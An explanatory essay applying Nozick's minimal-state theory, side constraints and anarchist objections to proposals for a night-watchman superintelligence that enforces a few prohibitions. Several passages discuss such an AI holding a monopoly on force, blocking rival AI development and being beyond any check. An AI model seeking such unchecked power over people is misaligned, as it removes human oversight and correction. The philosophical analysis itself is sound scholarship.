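# Nozick's minimal state as a model for a superintelligent protector

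## Can a protector enforce non-interference without interfering?

A night-watchman state protects everyone in its territory against force, theft, fraud and breach of contract, and does nothing more. The idea belongs to classical liberal theory, and the philosopher Robert Nozick gave its best-known defence in 1974. Since 2022, several writers on artificial intelligence have applied the idea to an AI system more capable than any rival, whose only task would be to stop people, states and other AI systems from attacking one another. The difficulty is that any such protector, human or artificial, relies on force or the threat of force, so it has to interfere with somebody to enforce non-interference.

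Suppose a man believes his neighbour has robbed him and goes to take his goods back and punish the thief. The neighbour pays a protection firm, whose guards stop the man at the gate and hold him there without knowing whether the neighbour is guilty. If he is, the guards have used force on someone who wronged nobody to shield someone who did, but if he is innocent, they have saved him from an assault.

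Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagined nearly this scene. His man is an "independent", someone who lives among the firm's customers but has not joined them and enforces his own rights. When the firm steps in, he tells it to get out of his way because its client deserves punishment, he has a right to inflict it, and the firm's ignorance of this is not his fault. The firm could let him go ahead and penalise him afterwards only if he had picked the wrong person or gone too far, but by then the neighbour may be badly hurt or dead. Or it could hold him back until it had found out the truth, on the ground that the chance of a mistake is high enough to justify the delay. Nozick leaned towards holding him back, and saw that this raises the harder question of whether the man may fight back if the firm punishes him for acting without its permission and he was right about the robbery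 all along.

### Locke's state of nature and the right to punish

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to Nozick's meeting with the economist Murray Rothbard, who argued from individual rights that every state, even a minimal one, does wrong. Nozick wanted a theory that also began from rights but left room for a state. He concluded that only a minimal state can be legitimate, and that its officials may not force some citizens to help others or forbid people things for their own good. He also admitted that the book contains no precise theory of what rights rest on. That is a serious gap for a protector, whose job is to know where one person's rights end and another's begin.

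He started from the English philosopher John Locke, whose *Second Treatise* (1690) describes a "state of nature" in which people live without government but under a moral law. Within that law they may do as they like with themselves and their possessions, but they may not harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. Locke allowed two remedies against those who break the law. The victim, or anyone acting for him, may recover enough to make good the loss. Anyone, victim or not, may also punish the offender, in proportion to the offence and only as far as reparation and restraint require. So in a state of nature, if the neighbour did rob the man at the gate, the man may take back what he lost and exact a fair penalty without anyone's permission, and a passing stranger could punish the neighbour in his place.

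The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Nozick by distinguishing liberty-rights from claim-rights. A person has a *liberty-right* to do something when he has no obligation to refrain from it. He has a *claim-right* when others have an enforceable obligation towards him, such as an obligation to leave him alone. What people ordinarily call a right is usually both. If the private right to punish is a right of this ordinary kind, the man does no wrong in punishing the thief, and the guards do wrong in stopping him, however good their intentions. This leaves open whether the right belongs to a man who merely happens to be correct and cannot show it, and much of Nozick's later argument depends on the answer.

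Locke thought that in the state of nature, where there is no government, people who judge their own cases would give themselves the benefit of the doubt, overestimate the harm they have suffered, and punish too harshly. Those they punish would feel wronged and retaliate. Such a feud has no reliable ending, because even when one side says it has finished, the other cannot be sure that it has stopped feeling entitled to more. Some people are also too weak to enforce their rights at all. Locke concluded that government is the proper remedy. Nozick wanted to see first how much people could fix through voluntary arrangements, and only then ask whether government was worse than the problems it was meant to solve. He argued that people would hire protection firms, that one firm would come to dominate each territory, and that this firm would grow into a state without anyone planning it.

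### The two marks of a state

For that answer to mean anything he had to say what separates a state from a large security company. He settled on two features.

One of Nozick's conditions for a state is a monopoly on deciding who may use force. A state need not be the only body that uses force, since, as he noted, the Mafia does so inside functioning states. Claiming the monopoly is not enough, because anyone can claim it. His working condition was that the organisation announces that it will punish, as far as its means and other priorities allow, everyone it finds to have used force without its permission. He offered this only as a necessary condition, and thought a complete definition would be messy.

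The other mark of a state is that it owes protection to everyone within its borders, including those who pay little or nothing towards it, whereas a company guards only its paying customers.

The firm at the gate has neither mark of a state at first, because it only guards one customer against one man. But if its managers announce that nobody may punish any of their customers except by a procedure they approve, the firm moves much closer to a monopoly on force, and every independent in the neighbourhood loses part of the right to punish wrongdoers that Locke said everyone has.

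### The night watchman as a superintelligence

A superintelligence here means a hypothetical AI system that far surpasses the ablest humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including strategy and invention. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) called the prospect speculative but expected it to bring many political problems. One of those problems is what to let such a system do. A *steward of civilisation* would be an agent charged with protecting civilisation as a whole, on behalf of the people who live in it, and strong enough to enforce its decisions. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) contrasts a wide mandate, under which an immensely wise "sovereign AI" makes all the important decisions, with a narrow one, under which a nightwatchman enforces a short list of prohibitions and otherwise leaves people to govern themselves.

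The narrow version has brought Nozick back into discussion. Part of its appeal is that a few prohibitions look easier to write down than the whole of human values. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024) describes, and then questions, the wider hope that AI systems with suitable ethical rules would be unlikely to do serious harm, and that a morality of duties and prohibitions is an attractive source for those rules. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, was using the term "night watchman" in this sense by August 2022. He posts as davidad on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, and wrote there that his phrase "is certainly downstream of Nozick's concept" (*All of davidad's Comments + Replies*). *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) also begins from Nozick's state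 and applies its duties to geopolitics. Its author learned only after writing it that Dalrymple and the engineer Eric Drexler had very similar ideas in 2022. Forethought, a research organisation, has since extended the idea to colonies around other stars.

These writers mostly took from Nozick his account of what a protector does. His argument that a protector could reach its position without wronging anyone starts from customers who freely hire competing firms. A system that a laboratory builds, or that two governments build by treaty, has no such history, so its defenders need some other justification for letting it rule on anybody's use of force.

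### Five questions in one paradox

In this report, "protector's paradox" means the difficulty of enforcing non-interference without interfering. Nozick did not use the term. It covers five questions, and someone may well answer yes to one and no to another.

In Nozick's theory, a person's rights set a boundary around him that others may not cross without his consent. Nozick treated these rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent itself may do even when crossing one boundary would prevent more crossings. He gave the example of a mob, enraged by a crime, that is burning its way through part of a town and would calm down if someone punished a man he knew to be innocent. Punishing the man would prevent dozens of violations, but the side constraint forbids it. A protector instructed to minimize the total number of violations would punish him.

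May the protector forbid others to enforce their own rights? The guards at the gate do this. They don't propose to sacrifice an innocent person, and they demand only that their judgement come before the man's. But they back the demand with force, and if he is right about the robbery, he has done nothing to forfeit his freedom to act. A superintelligence's prohibition would cover more than individual acts of revenge. The night watchman in *A night-watchman ASI* would stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI system unless it was satisfied that the system was safe, which would take away a means of self-defence before anybody had used it.

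Universal protection costs money, and others must cover the share of those who cannot pay. Nozick conceded that this makes the night-watchman state look redistributive, and that its defenders must explain why they may force people to pay for their neighbours' police but not their neighbours' food. He looked for an explanation in compensation. Returning stolen money is not redistribution, and perhaps protecting an independent is not either, if the protector has deprived him of his own means of defence and owes him compensation. An AI protector might avoid part of the problem by earning its own income. *A night-watchman ASI* suggests letting it trade in the world economy, whereas Forethought lists collecting taxes as a possible duty.

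It is also unclear what counts as interference. A guard who grabs someone's arm plainly interferes, but Nozick raised a less obvious case in a footnote. A rich enemy buys all the land around a man's house, trapping him there unless he trespasses, though no one has touched him or taken anything from him. Nozick thought that libertarian theory needed an extra condition on the transfer of property to deal with such cases. Surveillance is also a doubtful case, because a protector must watch for attacks in order to prevent them, and people disagree about whether being watched is already a kind of invasion. In the AI proposals, "boundary" has a causal meaning as well as a moral one. The causal boundary separates an agent from its surroundings, and it need not fall in the same place as the moral boundary.

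A protection agency that judges disputes between its paying clients and outsiders has a stake in the outcome, so Locke's worry about people judging their own cases applies to it too. Nozick considered what could hold back an "outlaw agency" that turned on the public. Other agencies might combine against it, or people might refuse to deal with its clients. He added, fairly, that one can ask the same about a state. Neither check would be worth much against a protector stronger than all its possible opponents together. Dalrymple acknowledged this drawback of a night watchman in a 2022 remark, collected in the LessWrong post *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality*, that a single failure of its robustness would be final. Forethought's writers say they would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that the night watchman would enforce only its narrow code.

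Nozick holds that a dominant agency, the protection firm that nearly everyone in a territory has joined, can become a minimal state without wronging anyone, provided that it compensates the people it forbids to act for themselves. Individualist anarchists such as Rothbard reply that the monopoly itself violates the rights of peaceful people, even if they are compensated. Kantians hold that no private party may impose its own judgement on its equals, however sound that judgement is, and that rights therefore need a public authority that can act in everyone's name. Republican political philosophers object to domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, and a protector with such power dominates people even if it never uses it. Those who propose an AI protector believe that one with a narrow enough task would leave people safer than they would be among rival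 superintelligences, and freer than they would be under a machine that decided everything for them.

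## Rights as limits on action, not totals to be minimised

Nozick reached this part of the protector's paradox through a charge of inconsistency. He imagined an ultraminimal state, an arrangement between a market of protection firms and a night-watchman state. It has a monopoly on all use of force except immediate self-defence, and it protects only those who buy its policies. People who have not paid may not punish a thief themselves or hire someone else to do it, and the ultraminimal state will not do it for them. It would become a minimal state if everyone, or at least everyone in need, received a tax-funded voucher for a protection policy.

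Nozick argued that a person can care about rights by refusing to violate them, whatever other people do, without aiming for as few violations as possible. A defender of the ultraminimal state can therefore hold, without contradiction, that a state may only protect rights, because doing anything more would violate them, and still be willing to leave some people's rights unprotected.

### Goals and side constraints

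Both attitudes can take the form of an instruction for choosing between acts. Let C stand for the things that nobody may do to another person without consent, such as killing him or taking his property, and let G be whatever goal the agent has. Under side constraints the instruction is:

*Among the acts that do not violate C, choose the one that best achieves G.*

Under what Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", avoiding violations becomes the goal itself:

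*Among all available acts, choose the one that leads to the smallest weighted total of violations of C.*

The weights are there because some violations are worse than others. If v₁(a) is the number of murders that will happen when the agent does act a, v₂(a) the number of thefts, and so on, and w₁ and w₂ express how serious each kind is, then the agent has to minimise

w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + …

A total of rights violations counts every violation the same way, whoever commits it. A side constraint applies only to the agent's own acts, and it rules out the forbidden ones before the agent compares its options.

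Critics of ordinary utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, often object that it would have us punish an innocent man to calm a mob. Nozick argued that a utilitarianism of rights, which aims to minimise the weighted total of rights violations, has the same problem, because punishing the man would lower that total by preventing the mob's violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* classifies this theory as a form of consequentialism, because it judges acts only by how much good they bring about, even though it counts unviolated rights as part of the good.

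### The raiders

Suppose raiders are about to kill ten people in a village. A protector can do nothing, and all ten will die. It can use force against the raiders alone and drive them off after they have killed three. Or it can kill one innocent villager against whom the raiders have a grudge, and they will go home. Suppose also that each killing of an innocent person has a weight of 1, and that harm to the raiders does not count, because by attacking they have lost the right not to face force in return.

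| Act | Killed by raiders | Killed by protector | Total | Utilitarianism of rights | Side constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 10 | 0 | 10 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Use force on the raiders | 3 | 0 | 3 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Kill one innocent villager | 0 | 1 | 1 | Required | Forbidden |

Utilitarianism of rights requires the protector to kill the villager. It also makes fighting the raiders wrong, because that leaves two more people dead than killing the villager would. Side constraints forbid killing the villager but allow the protector either to fight or to stay out. If the protector also has the goal of saving lives, it will fight. Without that goal, it could stay out and let ten people die without breaking any constraint. Nozick said he did not mean to imply that morality contains goals that people must pursue.

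A duty to fight would need another source, usually a contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Nozick agreed with the anarchists that having a right does not by itself entitle someone to have it protected, and that people mostly get protection by agreement. If the ten villagers have bought policies, the protector owes them a defence. If they have not, the ultraminimal state can ignore them without contradicting itself, provided that there is a real moral difference between killing people and letting them die. An AI protector given only constraints would never attack an innocent person, but it may never help one either.

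The example is also simpler than most fights. Suppose the raiders tie captives to the front of their trucks, so the protector cannot hit the raiders without hitting the captives. Nozick discussed a similar case, in which innocent people are strapped to an aggressor's tanks, and called them "innocent shields". He also discussed "innocent threats", such as a man thrown down a well who will crush the person at the bottom. He thought that a ban on aggression does not rule out defending oneself against an innocent threat, but he did not say what one may do to a shield, or whether a shield may fight back. He admitted that anyone who puts non-aggression at the centre of a theory has to settle these cases at some point. Until somebody does, the protector cannot work out from "do not violate C" whether it may fire on the trucks.

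### Can a constraint be rewritten as a goal?

In a long footnote, Nozick considered a way of turning side constraints back into a goal. Each person could distinguish in his goal between his own violations and other people's, and give his own an infinite negative weight. Then no number of prevented violations could make up for committing one. In the raiders case, the protector would score each act as

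score = −M × (innocent people it kills) − (innocent people others kill).

With M = 1, this is utilitarianism of rights again. With M = 5, killing the villager scores −5 and fighting scores −3, so the protector fights. But if fighting is impossible, the alternative is staying out, which scores −10, so the protector kills the villager. Only an infinite M rules out the killing whatever the other numbers are.

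Nozick pointed to a mathematical parallel in a 1968 book on nonlinear programming by Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick. The book presents methods for turning a minimisation problem with constraints into a series of problems without any. In a common version, the solver adds a penalty to the quantity it is minimising whenever a solution breaks a constraint, then raises the penalty step by step so that the solutions approach one that respects the constraint. Nozick found both the methods and their limitations interesting.

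If the protector's own killings of innocent people have infinite weight, its score falls to minus infinity after the first one and cannot fall further if it kills a hundred more. Almost any use of force also carries some small chance of killing a bystander, which makes the expected loss infinite, so the protector could hardly use force at all. A large finite weight M avoids both problems, but then preventing enough killings can outweigh the constraint. With M = 1,000, the protector will kill one innocent person to prevent 1,001 killings.

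Nozick called such conversions "gimmicky". He thought that a careful definition should not count a view as aiming at an end state merely because someone can rewrite it in this way. He noted that the rewritten goal has to contain expressions like "my doing something", which seems to be the central point. Suppose two protectors, A and B, both use the formula with an infinite M. A ranks a world in which B kills someone above a world in which A does, and B ranks the two worlds the other way round, so the formula does not give everyone the same state of the world to bring about. Some philosophers have since taken the idea more seriously than Nozick did and defend an "agent-relative" consequentialism, in which the value of an outcome may depend on who is evaluating it. Anyone who writes an objective function for a night-watchman superintelligence, as Dalrymple has tried to do, must likewise choose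 whether the function counts everybody's violations or treats the system's own separately.

Nozick wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints are absolute or may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and what the theory would look like if they may. Vallentyne (2006), in *Robert Nozick, Anarchy, State and Utopia*, reads him as holding that rights are nearly absolute, with a possible exception for great social catastrophes. For a protector whose main purpose is to prevent catastrophes, the exception could matter more than the rule. If the raiders were going to kill a million people, a protector with such an exception might have to kill the villager after all, and somebody would have to decide in advance how many deaths make a catastrophe.

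### Persons as ends and separate lives

Nozick's case for treating rights as constraints begins with Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves and that nobody may treat them merely as means. A tool is the clearest example of a means, because its owner may use it however he likes to get his job done. Nozick imagined a tool lent on a condition that the borrower may break only if he stands to gain enough. He said that it is still a tool, and that only a condition no gain can override stops it from being one for the uses the condition forbids. He added that Kant told people always to treat humanity as an end, and did not tell them to minimise how often anyone treats it as a mere means.

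The comparison makes the open question about catastrophes harder to answer. If others may kill a person whenever the stakes are high enough, then by Nozick's own account that person resembles the borrowed tool, with a very demanding condition on their use.

Nozick also grounds these limits in the separateness of persons. Someone who puts up with the dentist to avoid worse pain later is both the person who suffers and the person who benefits. Nozick argued that this does not justify harming one member of society to spare others a greater harm, because society is not itself a person who suffers and benefits. There are only individual people. Using one of them for the others' sake harms him and helps them, and if he loses his only life, he gets nothing in return.

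The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two weaknesses in Nozick's argument for side constraints. First, he suggests that utilitarians believe in a social super-person, but they don't need to. They can say that it is rational to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, and that accepting pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later is the special case in which only one person is involved. Nozick therefore has to deny that harms and benefits add up across different lives. Second, his claim that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others" is ambiguous. It can mean that nobody has to sacrifice himself for the greater good, or that anyone who sacrifices him wrongs him. Side constraints require the second claim, which does not follow from the first.

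Nozick also thought that any idea strong enough to support side constraints would support a specifically libertarian constraint, a ban on aggression. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), objects that Nozick's chapter slides from "some" to "all", or from "to some extent" to "entirely". A person may have strong protection against being sacrificed without being protected from every small imposition. Vallentyne gives the example of pricking someone's finger without permission to save many lives, which many people would allow. If they are right, the protector's constraints need exceptions for trivial intrusions as well as for catastrophes.

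### One violation to prevent five

Nozick asked whether side constraints are irrational. If it matters so much that nobody violates a constraint, how can concern for that constraint lead someone to refuse the one violation that would prevent several others? Samuel Scheffler made this into the standard objection. *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (Scheffler 1994, first published in 1982) describes an agent who must choose between harming one innocent person and letting five other agents do exactly the same harm to five other innocent people. Scheffler assumes that the agent has no other option and that nothing else of moral importance depends on the choice. The protector in the village would be in much the same position if fighting were not an option.

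Scheffler did not dispute the common feeling that the agent should not harm the one, but he wanted a reason for it, and he thought that Nozick's appeal to inviolability did not supply one. All six people are equally inviolable, and someone will violate at least one of them whatever the agent does. If it is bad to treat one person as a means, it is surely at least as bad to treat five people that way. Switching attention to the agent does not help, because five people doing wrong is at least as bad as one doing wrong, and five damaged relationships between wrongdoer and victim are at least as bad as one. Whatever makes a violation bad, there will be more of it if the agent refuses.

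Scheffler, who was not defending utilitarianism, thought that people may give extra weight to their own lives and projects, so they do not always have to do what is best overall. But he could not find a reason to forbid them from doing what is best overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found the same gap in Nozick, between saying that a person does not have to sacrifice himself and saying that others may not sacrifice him.

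The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the puzzle relies on two consequentialist ideas that Nozick had rejected on his way to side constraints, namely that acts are wrong because of their bad results and that bad results add up across people. But Scheffler had already tried to state the puzzle without them. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985), he answered Philippa Foot, who held that calling the outcome of an unjust act a "better state of affairs" makes no clear sense outside consequentialist theories. Scheffler said that he did not need the phrase, only the claims that fewer violations will occur if the agent acts one way and that it is morally preferable for no violations to occur than for any to occur. He argued that defenders of constraints need to accept this preference, because otherwise they cannot explain why people should keep to the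 constraints when they would gain by breaking them.

Someone can consistently prefer no murders to any murders without preferring one to five. But they would have to defend the claim that the number of murders doesn't matter, which is hard to believe when five people are about to die.

In a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, Thomas Nagel accepts that a state must stop its citizens from violating one another's rights, but says that its duty not to violate them itself is even stronger, and may sometimes rule out policies that would reduce the total number of violations. A night watchman would need the same priorities. Stating these priorities does not give the reason for them, which Scheffler had asked for. In *Personal Rights and Public Space*, Nagel (1995) finds the reason in a status that every member of the moral community has, which is not a good that society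 can produce in larger or smaller amounts.

Frances Kamm worked out this idea in the most detail. Her *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status* (1992) connects the restrictions on harming people with the idea that each person is an end in himself. *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (Burri, 2016) explains her argument with a version of the trolley problem. A killer has tied five people to a track and sent a trolley towards them, and a bystander on a bridge can stop it only by pushing a very large man into its path. If the killer kills the five, he wrongs them but does not change their status, because they remain people whom nobody may kill for fun. Pushing the man would not change his status either, but a moral rule that *permitted* pushing him would. Under such a rule everyone, including the five on the track, would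 be someone whom others may kill to save a greater number.

This does answer Scheffler's point that someone inviolable suffers a violation either way. "Inviolable" in Kamm's sense describes what others may do to a person. Refusing to push the man is what his inviolability requires, not an attempt to produce as much inviolability as possible. The harder question is why anyone should care so much about this status if more people die as a result. Burri, drawing on a line of thinkers influenced by Kant, answers that people who can choose their own aims have reason to want authority over their own bodies and minds, whether or not it makes them safer. Kamm adds that people also care whether they live or die, so concern for what happens to them can sometimes outweigh their inviolability.

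Michael Otsuka used the same idea against her in *Are deontological constraints irrational?* (2011). According to Burri, he suggests that sovereignty over oneself includes the power to enforce one's rights, and that this power would be greater if people were allowed to enforce them by harming an innocent bystander. A rule that allowed someone to push the man off the bridge would make everyone less inviolable but make everyone's rights more enforceable, and everyone might end up more sovereign on balance.

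Burri replies by comparing persons with states. Since Hugo Grotius in the seventeenth century, writers on the law of nations have agreed that a state under attack may fight its attacker but may not seize what it needs from a neutral neighbour. If it could, no state would be fully sovereign, because each would hold its territory only until another state needed it. She argues that people, likewise, may use force on those who have made themselves liable to it by attacking, but that a right to use uninvolved people as well would weaken the sovereignty it was meant to strengthen. Her defence supports firm but not absolute constraints, since she concedes that people also need rights that work in practice, and that it is permissible to step on an unwilling person's toes if this saves five people from a murderer.

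Bruns (2021) divides the problem into a "rationality paradox" and a "value paradox". The rationality paradox is Scheffler's, and a defender can answer it by basing constraints on something that reducing the number of harms does not promote, as Kamm does. But this answer leads to the value paradox, because when several people are about to suffer severe harm, it seems wrong to care about anything except preventing as much of it as possible. Bruns's own solution, "hyperinviolability", gives a person's moral standing priority over the importance of what might happen to people, and treats this priority as agent-neutral, the same for everyone. Other philosophers think constraints must always be agent-relative. The charge that side constraints are irrational looks much weaker than it did in 1982, but philosophers still disagree about how much weight a person's inviolability should have against other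 people's lives.

### What a protector may claim

A protector can therefore fight the raiders, refuse to kill the innocent villager and accept that more people will die as a result, without contradicting itself. A protector that followed a utilitarianism of rights would save some of those lives, but people could never be sure that it would not kill one of them to reduce the total number of rights violations.

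At this stage Nozick claimed only that the defender of the ultraminimal state can be consistent, and he noted that a consistent position need not be acceptable. The defender is consistent, he wrote, if he believes that forcing people to contribute to others' welfare violates their rights, but that failing to give people what they need, even for their own protection, does not. He added that the defender must also not regard the monopoly on force as itself a violation of rights.

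The raiders example does not test that condition, because the raiders are attackers. The man at the gate, who has come to punish his neighbour for robbery, may not be one. If he is right about the robbery and intends only a fair penalty, he threatens nobody's rights, so the guards cannot justify holding him back by calling him an attacker. They also cannot argue that stopping everyone like him will prevent more wrongful punishments than it causes wrongful restraints, because that is a utilitarianism of rights. A protector that keeps to side constraints therefore needs another justification for stopping him, and Nozick looked for one in the risk that the man is mistaken.

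## The anarchist reply: a monopoly protector breaks the rights it enforces

In 1969 Roy Childs wrote an open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand to convert her to free-market anarchism. Rand held that nobody may start the use of force, but also that a small government should have a monopoly on it. Childs pointed out that a citizen might prefer to hire a different protector or set one up. A government that closes that service down starts the use of force against someone who has harmed nobody, while one that allows it becomes a competitor in a market and is no longer a government. Rand responded by cancelling Childs's subscription to her newsletter. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, describes the exchange as part of the background to Nozick's book.

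Nozick took the dilemma more seriously. He argued that the dominant agency may stop independents from using risky methods of enforcement on its clients. Under his principle of compensation, stopping them does them no wrong if the agency makes up for the disadvantage, normally by protecting them against those clients cheaply or for free. Several anarchists attacked this answer in the first volume of the *Journal of Libertarian Studies* in 1977. They wanted guards, courts and arbitrators to compete for customers under one basic law that bans every firm from invading anyone's person or property.

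In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, published in Mises Daily, Rothbard argues that nobody may coerce a person who is not "directly engaged in an overt act of aggression". Suppose the man at the gate hires a small firm to recover his stolen goods instead of going himself. The firm investigates, correctly concludes that the neighbour is the thief, and sends two people to bring the goods back. If the dominant agency's guards turn them away by force, the guards are aggressors under Rothbard's rule.

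Rothbard also asked what right the agency has to close a court that settles disputes between the small firm's own customers. This objection fails because Nozick did not let the agency interfere in disputes among outsiders. That limit makes it harder for him to show later that the agency is a state.

### Risk as a reason for force

Rothbard thought that a protector allowed to act against mere risk could act against almost anyone. It could lock up all the teenage boys in whichever group has the highest crime rate until they grow out of it, as long as it compensated them with good food and job training. It could ban alcohol, since drunk people commit more crimes, and hand out free grape juice as compensation. He also denied that anyone can measure most of these risks. Lotteries and roulette wheels have exact odds because the same event happens over and over, and human actions are rarely like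 that.

Nozick can reply that the agency needs a much narrower principle. Sanders reconstructs two arguments for it in *The Free Market Model Versus Government*. The first is that everyone has a right not to be punished without a fair and reliable procedure, and clients pass the enforcement of that right to their agency. The second is that, though no such right exists, it is wrong to punish a person without knowing that he is guilty, even if he turns out to be, and a bad procedure cannot supply that knowledge. Nozick added that anyone may resist a procedure he knows nothing about until he gets information about its reliability.

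This covers the man at the gate but not Rothbard's teenagers. The man has come to use force on a particular person, which is more than having a worrying profile. Warren, who sides with Rothbard, distinguishes starting to cross a boundary, as an armed robber does when he breaks into a house, from making a crossing more likely, as known robbers may do by meeting for pizza. The man at the gate is starting to cross a boundary. Whether he has a right to do so depends on the neighbour's guilt, which the guards don't know. Nozick could therefore give up his general principle about risk and still defend the guards' right to hold the man until they have seen his evidence.

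Rothbard rejected all procedural rights. He argued that a genuine right only requires others to leave someone alone, whereas a right to a low-risk trial requires skilled people to provide one. But Nozick's right forbids punishment without a reliable procedure, and doesn't oblige anyone to hold a trial. Rothbard also cited a better objection from the philosopher Jeffrey Paul, that people would need a procedure for deciding which procedures are acceptable, then another for deciding on that one, and so on. Somebody has to end this regress, and in Nozick's account the dominant agency does so by deciding which procedures it will accept.

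Sanders describes an independent, Joe Bock, who reads tea leaves to find out who stole his porcelain rocking chair. Joe regards the agency's investigations and court hearings as an elaborate superstition, and worries that they might find him guilty of something. If the agency may forbid his tea-leaf reading because it endangers the agency's clients, it seems that Joe may forbid the hearings because they endanger him.

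Nozick agreed that Joe has the same right as the agency to resist unreliable procedures. The difference is that the agency is strong enough to act on its own judgement against everyone, while Joe is not. This lets the agency off the charge of claiming a privilege, but the right that everyone shares is a right to stop procedures that really are unreliable. When the agency forbids a good procedure by mistake, it wrongs the person who used it, and its strength only means that he can do nothing about it. (That a power answers to nobody is an objection in itself for Kantians and republicans.)

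The right to be assured of a procedure's reliability justifies delaying a man who sets out to enforce his own claim against a neighbour, but not the rest of what Nozick wanted. Nozick held that the agency may also punish the man afterwards for using a bad method, even if the neighbour was guilty. Sanders doubts this. If the man believes that his neighbour robbed him, is right, and takes no more than he is owed, it is not obvious that he deserves punishment for using a bad method. Sanders also thinks Nozick gave too little thought to milder measures, such as better locks and armed guards, which might lower the risk to clients enough to make a ban unnecessary.

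### Paying for a forced crossing

The legal scholar Randy Barnett, whom Rothbard quotes, put the objection to compensation bluntly: "all violations of rights should be prohibited. That's what right means." On this view, a wrongdoer owes compensation afterwards, but intending to pay doesn't entitle me to break into your house and smash the furniture.

Warren rejects Nozick's conclusion but thinks Barnett's objection is too quick. Nozick held that in a limited class of cases, where an activity might cross other people's boundaries, forbidding it and compensating the person forbidden does not violate his rights, so there is no violation for the money to cancel. Barnett's remark about what "right" means assumes the opposite without arguing for it.

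Rothbard's other complaints concern the amount of compensation. Nobody can observe how much worse off another person feels, and asking him gives him a reason to exaggerate. A single fervent anarchist, horrified by the arrival of the state, might refuse any sum. Nozick can answer this second complaint, because his principle compensates people for what they lose by being unable to do the forbidden thing, not for their distress about politics. But he admitted that he had no worked-out theory of what counts as a disadvantage, and without one it is hard to say what the agency owes.

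The form of payment is also odd. Advocates of compensation usually prefer cash, which people can spend as they like, but Nozick's agency compensates people with protection. Childs, in a passage that Rothbard quotes, observed that the agency forbids people to use its competitors and offers them "nothing less than the State" in return. Nozick suggests in passing that independents may turn the offer down, although he still thinks that a refused offer is enough to prevent a violation. Letting them take cash instead would be fairer, but then the agency would not protect them and would lose one of the two marks of a state. Nozick seems to have chosen protection because his conclusion depends on it.

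Nozick also had to explain why the agency need not buy the independents' agreement at whatever price they ask. He answered that paying someone not to endanger you is an unproductive exchange, because you would be just as well off if that person did not exist. Rothbard called this the "drop dead" principle, and pointed out that two people bidding for the same painting would each be better off without the other, though neither wrongs the other by bidding. The philosopher David Gordon, whom Rothbard credits, applied the test to the agency. Customers of smaller firms would be better off if the dominant agency did not exist, so it seems that they may prohibit it if they compensate it.

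Warren's larger objection concerns exceptions to the rule that crossing someone's rights requires their consent. Most believers in natural rights allow a few, such as treating an unconscious passenger on a plane, averting a catastrophe, or cutting across someone's lawn to escape an axe murderer. Nozick's principles of risk and compensation add more. Warren argues that if rights admit only the usual exceptions, no state that acts without consent is justified, but if they also admit Nozick's, there is no principled reason to think they permit only a minimal state. The philosopher Eric Mack, who is more sympathetic to Nozick, concludes that Nozick's principles permit a slightly larger state, which may also tax.

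Warren finds support for this in Nozick's later career. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate" and accepted taxes for shared public purposes and some limits on freedom of association. In 2001 he told an interviewer that he had never stopped calling himself a libertarian and had only become less hardcore. Warren reads this as the exceptions Nozick allowed in 1974 growing until little remained of the rule. That may be right, but Nozick's own explanation was that his earlier view had ignored what people express by acting together through democratic institutions. That reason for changing his mind tells us little about whether his argument for the minimal state was sound.

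### The road back to competition

Childs (1977), in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, tried to reverse Nozick's story, which goes from competing firms to a dominant agency, then to an ultraminimal state and finally to a minimal one. Nozick called his account an "invisible-hand" explanation, meaning that a state emerges without anyone intending it. Childs replied that outlawing competitors is a deliberate decision, and that if any invisible hand is at work, it leads from the minimal state back to a market. Mises Daily reprints the passage, which goes as follows:

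1. A new agency copies the minimal state's procedures exactly and lets state officials sit in on its trials.
2. The state cannot call the newcomer riskier than itself. If those procedures are too risky to allow, people may prohibit the state too, as long as they compensate whoever loses by it. The result is anarchy.
3. If the state tolerates the newcomer, it has to compete with it while paying both to protect the independents it has restricted and to keep watch on its rival. The newcomer has neither expense and charges less.
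4. Under financial pressure the state stops compensating anyone, and so becomes an ultraminimal state again. People who had accepted its protection only as compensation move to the newcomer.
5. Other firms follow and build up good records. The state finds it cheaper to make agreements with them than to watch them, so it is now only a dominant agency.
6. Having grown inefficient without competitors, it loses customers until it is one firm among many.

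The second step is very strong. Nozick accepted that the agency may not stop an independent from using a procedure the agency knows to be reliable, even against one of its own clients. An honest copy of the agency's procedure necessarily meets that condition, and an AI protector likewise could not justify stopping a rival that ran the same code. Nozick could say that a firm which copies the procedures and settles disputes with the agency by agreement has in effect joined it, since he counted a federation of agencies with a common appeals system as one dominant agency. Childs thought this made as much sense as calling all the world's farmers a monopoly on food.

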